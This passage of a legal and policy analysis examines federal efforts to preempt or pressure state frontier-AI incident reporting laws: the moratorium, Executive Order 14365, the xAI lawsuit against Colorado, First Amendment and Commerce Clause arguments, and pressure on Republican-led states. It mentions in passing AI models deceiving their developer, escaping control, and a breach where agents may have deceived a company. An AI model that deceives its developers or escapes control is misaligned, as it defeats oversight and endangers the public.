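Very little of the public debate was about incident reports from frontier developers, and no frontier reporting law was in force yet for senators to defend. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* contains a long list of laws, bills and lawsuits that Cantwell thought the compromise would endanger, covering addictive social media, chatbots for children, robocalls, election deepfakes, rent-setting software and privacy. Its section on AI governance includes California's rules on disclosing training data and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act.

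Some opponents did worry about more powerful AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, planned advertisements for conservative audiences about AI "going rogue". Greene wrote that nobody knew what AI could do in ten years, as Cheddar reported. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, which now campaigns for binding rules on frontier models, emphasized states' rights and consumer protection when it lobbied senators. Its examples of future concerns were jobs and online safety.

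Federal law required no frontier reports, so a senator who consistently objected to banning state laws without a federal replacement would also have opposed a narrower moratorium on frontier laws. But senators who mainly wanted to protect children or musicians might have accepted it.

### The defense bill

Supporters tried again in the fall through the National Defense Authorization Act, which authorizes military programs. Congress has passed this bill every year for more than six decades, so members often try to attach unrelated measures to it. The Center for American Progress reports that on November 17 House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption of state AI laws. Trump publicly backed the effort the next day.

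The Byrd Rule didn't apply to the defense bill, but senators could filibuster it. Bullock calculated that Republicans would need votes from seven Democratic senators and would have to offer them substantial federal AI rules in exchange. When he wrote on November 24, four days after the push began, supporters hadn't published their text.

Republicans also disagreed among themselves. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming told Semafor that she wanted a federal baseline that states could exceed, which is called floor preemption. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Leaders left the measure out of the defense bill in early December, and Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws later that month.

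Americans for Responsible Innovation credited the moratorium's defeat to a bipartisan movement of state lawmakers, parents, religious leaders, unions and whistleblowers. Their pressure probably helped, particularly with Republicans. But the 60-vote requirement alone may have been enough to defeat it, because the moratorium's supporters had offered Democrats little reason to agree. No recorded vote shows how many senators would have accepted a better offer.

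### Whether Congress protects the states

The legal scholar Herbert Wechsler argued in *The Political Safeguards of Federalism* (1954) that states' main protection against federal overreach is their role in choosing the federal government. Every state elects two senators, states draw most House districts, and presidential candidates compete for electoral votes state by state. National politicians therefore have reasons to respect state interests, and courts seldom need to intervene. The Supreme Court adopted much of this reasoning in 1985 when it allowed Congress to apply federal wage rules to San Antonio's transit system. State AI laws depend heavily on this political protection because Congress has broad power to preempt them.

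The moratorium's defeat gives Wechsler some support, since governors and attorneys general took their concerns to Congress and Blackburn fought to protect a Tennessee law. Larry Kramer, another legal scholar, argued in 2000 that political parties protect the states more than the Constitution's structure does, because state and national politicians in the same party need each other. Kramer's account fits the events of 2025 better. The Democrats could not have removed the moratorium alone, and Republican governors gave Republican senators a respectable reason to oppose something the president wanted.

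Senate procedure mattered at least as much as loyalty to the states. The Byrd Rule turned a national ban into a condition that states could refuse, and the filibuster made it very difficult to pass preemption through the defense bill. Both protections are weaker than they look because a majority of senators can change how the filibuster works or overrule the parliamentarian's advice. However, Thune had said earlier in 2025 that overruling her would amount to killing the filibuster.

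States would also have less political support if Congress targeted only frontier reporting. Seventeen Republican governors defended state authority over AI in 2025, but no Republican-led state had a frontier reporting law. A bill that preempted only the frontier reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, and left laws on child safety and performers' voices in place, could divide the coalition that defeated the moratorium.

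Some of the moratorium's critics would accept such a bill on the right terms. Bullock suggests that Congress could adopt federal transparency and whistleblower rules for frontier developers and preempt the matching parts of SB 53. Developers would then follow one set of rules and still have a legal duty to disclose information to the public. But if Congress also replaced incident reports to states with reports to a federal agency, a complicit executive branch could be the only recipient.

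## The December 2025 executive order and the lawsuit against Colorado

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, soon after Republican leaders left AI preemption out of the defense bill. The order directs federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and look for federal rules that might displace their laws. Almost a year later, the agencies had carried out only part of it. The Justice Department had joined one lawsuit against a state AI law, Colorado's, which the legislature replaced before any court ruled on it.

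### The order's instruments

The White House's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), criticizes only one state law by name, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. A draft that leaked in November had also attacked SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion", according to Bullock's *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025). The final version dropped both passages. Bullock then lowered his estimate of the likelihood that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

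The order could still affect reporting laws. It told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, including any that make developers "disclose or report information" in a way that would violate the Constitution. States with laws on the list would lose certain broadband funds. Other agencies would consider giving grants only to states that had no such law or agreed not to enforce it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service and broadcasting, would have to start considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of the list's publication. That standard would preempt conflicting state laws.

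Commerce missed the deadline. As of June 22, the department had published neither the list nor its notice about broadband funds, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. The FCC's 90-day period doesn't begin until Commerce publishes the list.

The Justice Department met its deadline, creating the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9. The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws. The department had formed another AI task force in November, which *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was nearly four months late. On July 1 it released a draft of its required policy statement on state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. The order also called for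 a proposal to Congress, which the White House released in March.

| Instrument | Progress | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | Created January 9, 2026 | Can sue, but only a court can block a state law |
| Commerce Department's list | Still unpublished in late June | None by itself |
| Condition on broadband funds | Still unpublished in late June | Could cost a state money if Commerce has the authority to impose it |
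| Conditions on other grants | No deadline | Depends on the statute behind each grant |
| FCC disclosure standard | Deadline depends on the Commerce list | Could preempt state laws only if Congress has given the FCC power over AI |
| FTC policy statement | Draft released July 1 | Guidance that binds neither states nor courts |

The order did not stop states from legislating. New York and Illinois both enacted their reporting laws after Trump signed it. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a December announcement from a technology trade group, describes bipartisan interest in regulating AI.

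### Colorado's AI Act and xAI's lawsuit

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" systems, those that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and education. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in outcome that nobody intended. Those businesses had to assess a system's effects and tell people when it had helped make a decision about them. Developers had to disclose how they trained a system and what risks of discrimination it carried. They also had to tell the state attorney general if a system had discriminated or was reasonably likely to, so the act was partly a reporting law. Each violation could cost $20,000.

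xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok model, sued on April 9, 2026, almost three months before the act was to take effect. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argued that the act violated the First Amendment by forcing the company to change Grok's answers and make statements it would not otherwise make. It also objected that the act applied to AI development anywhere in the country if it affected a single Colorado resident, and that important terms were too vague. Finally, the act exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which xAI said violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

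The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, its first intervention in a case against state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued only that the act violated equal protection, because it pushed developers to discriminate by race and sex to equalize results and excused discrimination meant to promote diversity. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, note that the department's complaint didn't mention effects on interstate commerce, the first legal ground the executive order suggests.

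The equal protection claim also gave the department its right to join. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the judge relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the United States intervene in any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. A developer would struggle to make such a claim against an incident reporting law. Without one, the department would need the judge's permission to intervene or would have to bring its own suit. It could also give the court its opinion without joining the case. It did this in August, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), by filing a statement supporting xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology.

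Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) granted the request on April 27. Weiser can't enforce the act or open an investigation until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continued. xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing its regulations. Violations during the pause remain protected from enforcement after it ends. The same terms apply to any replacement law passed in the 2026 legislative session.

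The legislature passed a replacement in May. Rocky Mountain Voice described a late-April draft that would have repealed the 2024 act before it took effect, removed the provisions that xAI and the Justice Department had attacked, and started on January 1, 2027. The replacement did not satisfy the administration, and the FTC's July draft still used Colorado's "recently revised" act as its example of a state law that could lead a company to deceive consumers. By mid-November the docket listed neither a request for an injunction nor a ruling on any of the constitutional claims.

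The lawsuit probably wasn't the main reason for the repeal. According to xAI's complaint, Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act with "reservations", and within weeks he, Weiser and the act's sponsor said they wanted to revise it. The legislature later postponed the act to June 30, 2026. The sponsor was already discussing a replacement framework in March 2026, the month before xAI sued. The suit may have led the legislature to act sooner, and it protected companies from enforcement in the meantime.

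Colorado's retreat is therefore weak evidence that California, New York or Illinois would give up a reporting law. The governors of those states had agreed to the versions they signed, and New York's attorney general has created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. The Justice Department's argument about discrimination doesn't obviously apply to a requirement to report incidents. But a complaint against SB 53 could reuse xAI's arguments about forced disclosure and out-of-state conduct with few changes.

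By early December 2026 the task force had apparently not sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and no court had ruled on whether either is constitutional. The same seems to be true of SB 315, which was only five months old. Even xAI, which has challenged AI laws in Colorado, California and Minnesota, does not seem to have challenged SB 53.

### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not unduly burden that commerce, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts use it mainly against laws that favor a state's own businesses over outsiders, which the AI reporting laws don't do. California's SB 53, for example, applies to several companies based in the state.

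Critics of state AI laws therefore rely on a looser test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The case arose when Arizona tried to make a grower pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that buyers would know where they came from. The Supreme Court said that a law treating everyone alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) that states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the national AI market to Congress. They don't think Congress's failure to act entitles states to pass sweeping laws.

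*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made this argument harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms that supply the state are elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, and all nine justices rejected the theory that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it controls business conduct in other states. If California can set conditions on sales that change how farmers in Iowa house their pigs, it can probably also require an AI company in San Francisco to file a report.

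*Ross* also gives challengers their best argument, because the justices disagreed about *Pike*. Six kept some form of its balancing test, and five thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of those five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, voted to uphold the ban only because she didn't think a court could weigh farmers' costs against the moral value of treating pigs better. A developer could argue that a court can more easily weigh compliance costs against safety improvements, and that a brief, confidential report improves safety very little.

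The states answer that the burden is also very small. Bullock points out that SB 53 requires safety protocols of a kind that every frontier developer already writes and publishes. He thinks courts would let legislatures decide whether such laws make people safer, and notes that the *Pike* opinion distinguished Arizona's rule from safety laws. Illinois's annual audit is easier to challenge because it costs much more than filling in a form. A developer might also object to telling Illinois officials about an event inside a California laboratory that affected nobody in Illinois.

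### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. Disclosure requirements are easiest to defend when they cover plain facts about a company's own business. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Because the information was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and described his own services, Ohio only had to show that its rule was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

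In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that lenient test to a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion post notices saying the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The notices were about someone else's services and a deeply controversial subject. The Court held, five to four, that the clinics were likely to win, but the majority added that it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

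The California law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI incident reporting because it required reports to a state official. Large social media companies had to tell the attorney general twice a year how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and other disputed content. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California, held that these reports probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies state their views on contentious subjects. In another case that year, the court found that California probably couldn't make online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content. Those assessments were to be confidential, so keeping reports confidential may not be enough to make a reporting law constitutional.

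A developer could use both decisions against internal-use summaries. It could argue that catastrophic risk is a disputed theory, as the leaked draft of the executive order suggested, and that California is forcing developers to give an opinion on it. California could answer that the earlier laws concerned what people read and watch online, while SB 53 concerns whether a model might help build a weapon or escape its developer's control. The wording of SB 53 also helps the state, because a developer must summarize "any assessment" it has made, so in principle it reports a judgment it has already reached.

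Incident reports are safer still, because they mostly contain a date and a plain account of what happened. Governments have long required such facts about plane crashes and workplace injuries. In 2011 a federal appeals court rejected an investment manager's claim that having to report its holdings confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission was unlawful compelled speech. A report on a deceptive model requires the developer to judge how much the deception increases catastrophic risk, but the rest of the report is factual. A court could strike down the summaries and leave the incident reports in place, but California would then lose the only document the laws require about an unreleased model's risks before an incident happens.

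An early ruling on another California law slightly favors the states. In December 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Cooper and colleagues reported in April that the trial court had refused a preliminary injunction and that xAI had appealed to the Ninth Circuit. That court could decide how the First Amendment applies to AI disclosure before anyone challenges SB 53.

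### Preemption without a new federal statute

Without a new act of Congress, the administration has to argue that an existing one already displaces state AI laws. The FTC's draft policy statement relies on the ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The agency reasons that people expect accurate answers from AI, so a company that secretly steers its model's answers for some other purpose may be deceiving them, even if it does so to obey a state law. In its announcement of the draft, the FTC says that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts" with the federal scheme (FTC 2026).

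This theory's main strength is that Section 5 is a federal statute with very broad wording. If a state law left a company no way to avoid deceiving its customers, the company couldn't obey both that law and Section 5, and the state law would have to give way. But the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concedes that a company may be able to avoid deception by being honest about what its model is meant to do. A company that can comply with Colorado's law and tell its customers so can obey both laws.

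Bullock found no earlier case in which the FTC had used the ban on deceptive practices to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the agency that it can't preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and that judging the accuracy of AI answers would violate the First Amendment. Miller and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*, reported doubts even among people who favor preemption. The statement is also only guidance, though a company suing a state could quote it.

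Even if courts accepted the theory, it would hardly affect incident reporting, because a developer can tell California about an escaped model without changing any of the model's answers. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk has much the same purpose as Section 5.

The order asks the FCC for a disclosure standard that preempts conflicting state laws, which would directly affect reporting. The proposal is weak because the Communications Act gives the agency power over telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption but called the attempt to stretch the act this far "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Courts have stopped the FCC before. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* cites a 2016 decision that overturned the agency's attempt to preempt limits on city-owned broadband in North Carolina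 and Tennessee. In 2019 another appeals court held that the FCC couldn't ban state net neutrality rules for a service it had said it lacked the power to regulate.

According to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), 24 attorneys general from both parties have already filed comments against FCC efforts that could preempt state AI rules. Even if an FCC standard preempted nothing, it might still matter, because a state could approve it under the federal equivalence clause in its own reporting law.

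### Conditions on federal grants

The order threatens broadband money from the same federal program that Senator Cruz had tied to the moratorium, but only the part that states had planned to spend on something other than building networks. Bullock cites an estimate that these "non-deployment" funds total more than $21 billion. Unlike the final versions of the moratorium, the order would penalize any state with a listed law, even one that had accepted no new money.

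Congress can attach conditions to federal money, within limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway funds from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. A condition must be clear and related to the purpose of the money, and it can't amount to coercion. In 2012, the Court ruled that it was coercive for Congress to threaten to take away all of a state's Medicaid funding, which was more than a tenth of an average state's budget. A federal agency also needs authorization from Congress for any condition it imposes.

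States would argue that Congress gave them the broadband money by formula and said nothing about AI. The order states that a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects and the growth of services that need fast connections. Bullock finds this implausible because a transparency rule for AI companies has no real effect on laying cable. In a similar case, the Transportation Department required states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of its grants. A federal judge in Rhode Island ruled against the department in November 2025, finding that it had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending.

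The administration has a better procedural argument. The broadband statute exempts the program's decisions from the ordinary law against arbitrary agency action, and requires courts to uphold them unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could reply that these limits don't apply to a challenge to the department's power to impose the condition at all, but courts accept that kind of argument only in narrow circumstances. Bullock thinks states would have at least a decent chance of winning.

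Other grants give the federal government more leverage. Federal agencies give states and local governments about $1 trillion a year, more than a quarter of it through programs in which agencies have some choice about who gets the money. Under the order, a state could keep both its law and its grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. This would suit a complicit executive because the state would still have a reporting law, and voters might not notice that a developer could ignore it without penalty.

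California and New York can probably afford to lose some broadband money, and their leaders have political reasons to defy Trump. Bullock expects the threat to work better on smaller, conservative states with large rural populations. The funding condition is therefore more likely to stop other states from passing reporting laws than to make the three states that already have them repeal theirs.

### How a lawsuit can weaken a law without a judgment

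A state can lose much of a law's benefit while it waits for a ruling. The Colorado pause was still in force in mid-November, more than six months after it began, and the parties had not yet argued the constitutional questions. A similar pause would be especially harmful to a reporting law. If a developer concealed an incident during the pause, and the state had agreed never to punish violations from that period, officials might never learn of the incident, even if the state won the case.

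A state also has a financial reason to settle. xAI sued under a federal civil rights statute, and a company that wins such a case can usually make the state pay its lawyers. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that people who win only a preliminary injunction can't collect these fees if the state then repeals the law and ends the case. A state that loses at the preliminary injunction stage can therefore save money by giving up before the final judgment. California also settled the *X Corp.* case before trial, agreeing in February 2025 not to enforce the reporting requirements that the appeals court had criticized.

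An agency that expects a lawsuit may also write narrow rules or avoid demanding details that a developer calls trade secrets. Other states may wait for the result of a lawsuit before passing their own laws. The Justice Department's support adds to this pressure, because a company that sues knows it won't face the state alone.

Most large developers have less reason than xAI to bring such a case. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, and suing to keep safety incidents secret would embarrass either of them. The Justice Department could sue without a developer, though it might have fewer arguments available. It can clearly sue to defend federal law against a conflicting state law, but it may need a statute that allows it to sue over a company's free speech rights. In 1980 a federal appeals court refused to let the federal government sue Philadelphia over police violations of residents'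 constitutional rights, because Congress had not authorized the suit.

California, New York and Illinois could also refuse the terms that Colorado accepted. If a court insisted on a pause, a state could ask the court to require developers to keep preparing incident reports and file them under seal, so that officials could read them if the state won.

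## White House pressure on Utah, Tennessee and other Republican-led states

The Trump administration has had more success against state AI bills than against state AI laws. In early 2026, White House officials intervened in at least five Republican-led states that were considering AI legislation. Legislators in three of them, Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, had proposed duties like those California's SB 53 places on frontier developers, but none of the three states enacted them.

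### Utah's transparency bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work in sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in January. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents to the state's AI policy office within 15 days and send it an internal-use summary every three months. A developer with a popular chatbot that children were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan. The maximum penalties matched New York's.

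Much of the bill's wording came from SB 53, including the exclusion for lawful federal activity, but the bill would have closed several of SB 53's gaps.

| | California SB 53 | Utah HB 286, January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Also reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
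| Statements about risk | No false or misleading statements | No false or misleading statements or omissions |
| Employees with special protection | Those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee of a frontier developer |
| Who may see internal-use summaries | Staff with a specific need to know | Also the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, if the office sends them |

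Utah would have had a better claim to a report on the Hugging Face breach than California did, because it wouldn't have needed to show that OpenAI's agents deceived the company. It would still have had to show that the breach materially increased catastrophic risk.

A House committee approved the bill 8–0 on January 27 (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told legislators in *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The one-sentence memo gave no reason beyond a conflict with the administration's AI agenda. According to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill without offering changes that would make it acceptable.

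The memo alone doesn't explain the bill's failure, because the House had put the bill on hold a week earlier, on February 5, according to *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), from the bill tracker PRIA. The private calls, which seem to have begun around the start of the month, may have contributed to that decision. The bill died in the House on March 6 without a floor vote. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, had moved to set it aside. Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the subject.

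Fiefia at first played down the conflict. In KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), he described the memo as a sign of "future partnership and dialogue". By April he was saying that defending states' rights was especially important when a fellow Republican held power, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). In June he beat sitting state senator Dan McCay in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). McCay had reportedly said that the bill would have driven Utah out of the AI business. Voters had other issues to consider, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't prevent Fiefia from winning.

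### Tennessee and Nebraska

In Tennessee, the White House asked for changes to a bill by Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, instead of rejecting it outright. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and disclose risks before releasing a model. They would also have had to report to the state attorney general every quarter, according to the trade group NetChoice.

On April 7 Yager told a Senate committee that the White House had called that morning and that he was amending the bill at its suggestion. The new version applied only to chatbots with more than a million users and at least $25 million in revenue. Axios quoted him as saying that it did not regulate a company "simply because they are a frontier developer". Chatbot operators would still have had to publish child-safety plans and report critical incidents to the attorney general within 15 days, according to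 Citizen Portal, which covers government meetings.

Despite the concession, the bill had not become law when the session ended on April 24. The state House passed its version 94–0 on April 16, but the Senate had sent Yager's back to committee the day before, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reported that legislators had meanwhile passed a separate chatbot safety bill with no votes against it. Yager's narrower version may therefore have seemed unnecessary.

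In Nebraska, Senator Tanya Storer's bill started as a transparency measure for AI developers, but after White House officials spoke to legislators, it covered only chatbots. The state enacted a chatbot safety law in April.

### Florida and Missouri

The proposals in Florida and Missouri weren't frontier reporting laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted an AI "Bill of Rights" that would give parents control over their children's use of companion chatbots and make companies tell customers when they were talking to an AI. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, reports that the White House contacted the speaker of the Florida House, Daniel Perez, in February about opposing it. The House refused to advance the legislation. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reports that Perez argued Trump wanted AI rules to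 come from Washington, and that DeSantis replied that Washington wasn't acting.

In Missouri, Senator Joe Nicola, also a Republican, proposed a bill that would always hold a person or organization liable for harm an AI system caused. It would also have denied AI systems legal personhood and made sharing certain deepfakes a felony. During the Senate debate, Senator Jamie Burger read all of Executive Order 14365 aloud. Burger and another rural Republican warned that the bill could cost Missouri about $900 million in federal broadband money, more than half of the $1.7 billion it had been awarded. Nicola answered that "an executive order is not law," according to Route Fifty's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026).

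The threat stalled the bill, even though the administration's power to withhold the money was doubtful and the Commerce Department hadn't published its list of "onerous" laws. Nicola then called Alex Meyer, the White House director of intergovernmental affairs, who told him that the bill was too broad and that some penalties were "a bit steep". By April 10 Nicola was writing an 11th version. He told Mitchell that officials had promised him a call with their AI policy staff, but a week later the call hadn't happened.

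Nicola had pointed out to his colleagues that Texas passed a broad AI law without losing any funding. Levy found no sign by mid-June that the administration had withheld money from any state. But a rural legislator who wrongly assumes the threat is empty could leave constituents without internet service, while the benefits of an AI liability law are harder to see. The threat also worked in Democratic-controlled Virginia, where legislators held back on AI bills for fear of losing broadband funds, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

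### What the administration will tolerate

The administration again objected to a patchwork of state rules. In the legislative framework it sent to Congress in March, the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security, and said states shouldn't regulate it. State Senator Michael McKell, the Utah bill's Senate sponsor, told KUER that the White House had raised national security concerns about the bill, but he didn't explain them. A confidential report to a Utah office seems unlikely to endanger the country unless the office leaked it.

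The administration has said it will not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. Levy lists Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, all with Republican governors, among the states that passed chatbot laws in 2026. But the White House still opposed Florida's proposal, which was largely about children, and the Utah bill, which included a child protection plan. In Tennessee, officials accepted the child-safety provisions once Yager removed the duties on frontier developers.

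Chatbot laws do little to expose a danger that a developer and the federal executive want to hide. These laws require companies to report harm to customers, especially children. A model that a company uses only internally, or supplies only to the president's office, has no such customers.

### "Managed federalism"

In a Lawfare article, *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, Ko and Stroud (2026) call the administration's approach "managed federalism". States keep their legal power to regulate AI, but the administration discourages them from using it by announcing which laws it dislikes and putting federal money at risk. Preemption requires a valid federal law, which a state can contest in court, but a phone call asking a legislator to amend a bill gives the state nothing to contest.

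States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, but Ko and Stroud argue that the total can hide a selective effect of the pressure, in which bills aimed at AI developers stall while others pass. The results in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska fit that description. Their Arizona example is weaker. They had helped develop a proposal there for labeling misleading AI-generated media, and legislators lost interest after the December order, though they acknowledge that the order may be only part of the explanation.

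Presidents have always lobbied other politicians. Not every failed bill should be attributed to federal pressure, because some Republicans who dropped these bills probably agreed with Trump. Burger, for example, doubted that Missouri could regulate a technology that crosses state lines.

Still, this method would be useful to a complicit executive. A bill must pass committees and both chambers and be signed by the governor, so a president may need only one well-placed ally to stop it. Utah Governor Spencer Cox had publicly said that AI regulation should be left to the states, but that made no difference because HB 286 never reached him.

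### Election spending

Legislators who sponsor AI laws also risk a well-funded campaign against them. Leading the Future, the political committee that fought New York's RAISE Act, raised $125 million in 2025 and had $70 million left at year's end, according to The Next Web. It supports candidates who favor uniform federal rules over state ones. The committee chose Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Such a campaign can deter legislators elsewhere from sponsoring AI laws, even if the target wins.

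Candidates who favor AI safeguards also have financial backing. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports such candidates in both parties and whose network of committees has pledged to spend $50 million. The two sides together put $1.3 million into congressional primaries in Utah, according to KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026). That money went to federal races, so Fiefia's victory in a state primary is weak evidence that a sponsor can survive a large campaign.

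Anthropic's donations help states pass reporting laws, but they could also compromise the officials who enforce those laws. An attorney general who owed an election to one developer's money might be slow to investigate that developer.

### If the presidency changed party

The White House's success has left California, New York and Illinois, all with Democratic governors, as the only states with frontier reporting laws. If a Democrat became president in January 2029, the laws would remain in force unless Congress preempted them or the states' own legislatures repealed them. But the attorneys general who enforce them might then belong to the president's party, and party loyalty could weaken enforcement in all three states at once.

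Democratic governors have already acted to block or weaken AI laws without a request from the White House. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 while a Democrat was president, Hochul had the RAISE Act rewritten, and Polis pressed Colorado's legislature to weaken its law on algorithmic discrimination. They acted out of concerns about the technology industry rather than to protect a president. Still, if a Democratic president asked such a governor to be lenient with a developer, the governor might already want to do so.

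A president would also find it easier to discourage enforcement than to get a law repealed, because repeal requires a public vote, while an attorney general can decide not to open an investigation. California's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't show whether the state would embarrass a Democratic White House.

Republicans' behavior in 2026 gives some reason to expect disagreement within a party. Besides Cox, DeSantis, Fiefia and Nicola, a group of Republican state lawmakers signed a joint letter criticizing the pressure on Utah and other states, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). In Texas, legislators of both parties defended their state's AI law when the December order threatened the state's broadband money, The Texas Tribune reported. Many Illinois Republicans voted for SB 315. But this resistance did not lead to a frontier reporting law in any Republican-led state.

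Republican-led states would have more reason to pass AI reporting laws under a Democratic president, who would also have less influence over their legislative leaders. The states could start with the text of Fiefia's bill. But New York's law takes effect more than a year after Hochul signed the original bill, so a state that began in 2029 might not receive its first reports until 2030.

New York could shorten that gap by sharing its reports with attorneys general in Republican-led states, which its law appears to allow. A sharing agreement signed before 2029 would be harder for a later governor to abandon quietly. Under the current administration, though, a Republican attorney general might warn the White House.

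## The 2026 bills in Congress: replace state reporting or set a minimum

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace state AI laws with one national standard. As of early December, none of the three main frontier AI proposals in Congress would override a stronger state law. This is of limited help to the states, because a state could keep its law and still not receive incident reports. An earlier bill would have overridden the state reporting laws but sent copies of incident reports to any state attorney general who signed up for them.

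### The White House framework and the June draft

In its March 20 legislative framework, the administration sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had abandoned the 2025 compromise on a state moratorium, proposed a rival plan for the first federal framework. Her plan included strict safeguards for children, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

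On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with two more members from each party. It left out child safety, which Obernolte wanted Congress to handle separately. Under the bill, for three years no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically about the development of AI models. The words "continue in effect" covered laws already in force. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the clause could have displaced all three state frontier laws.

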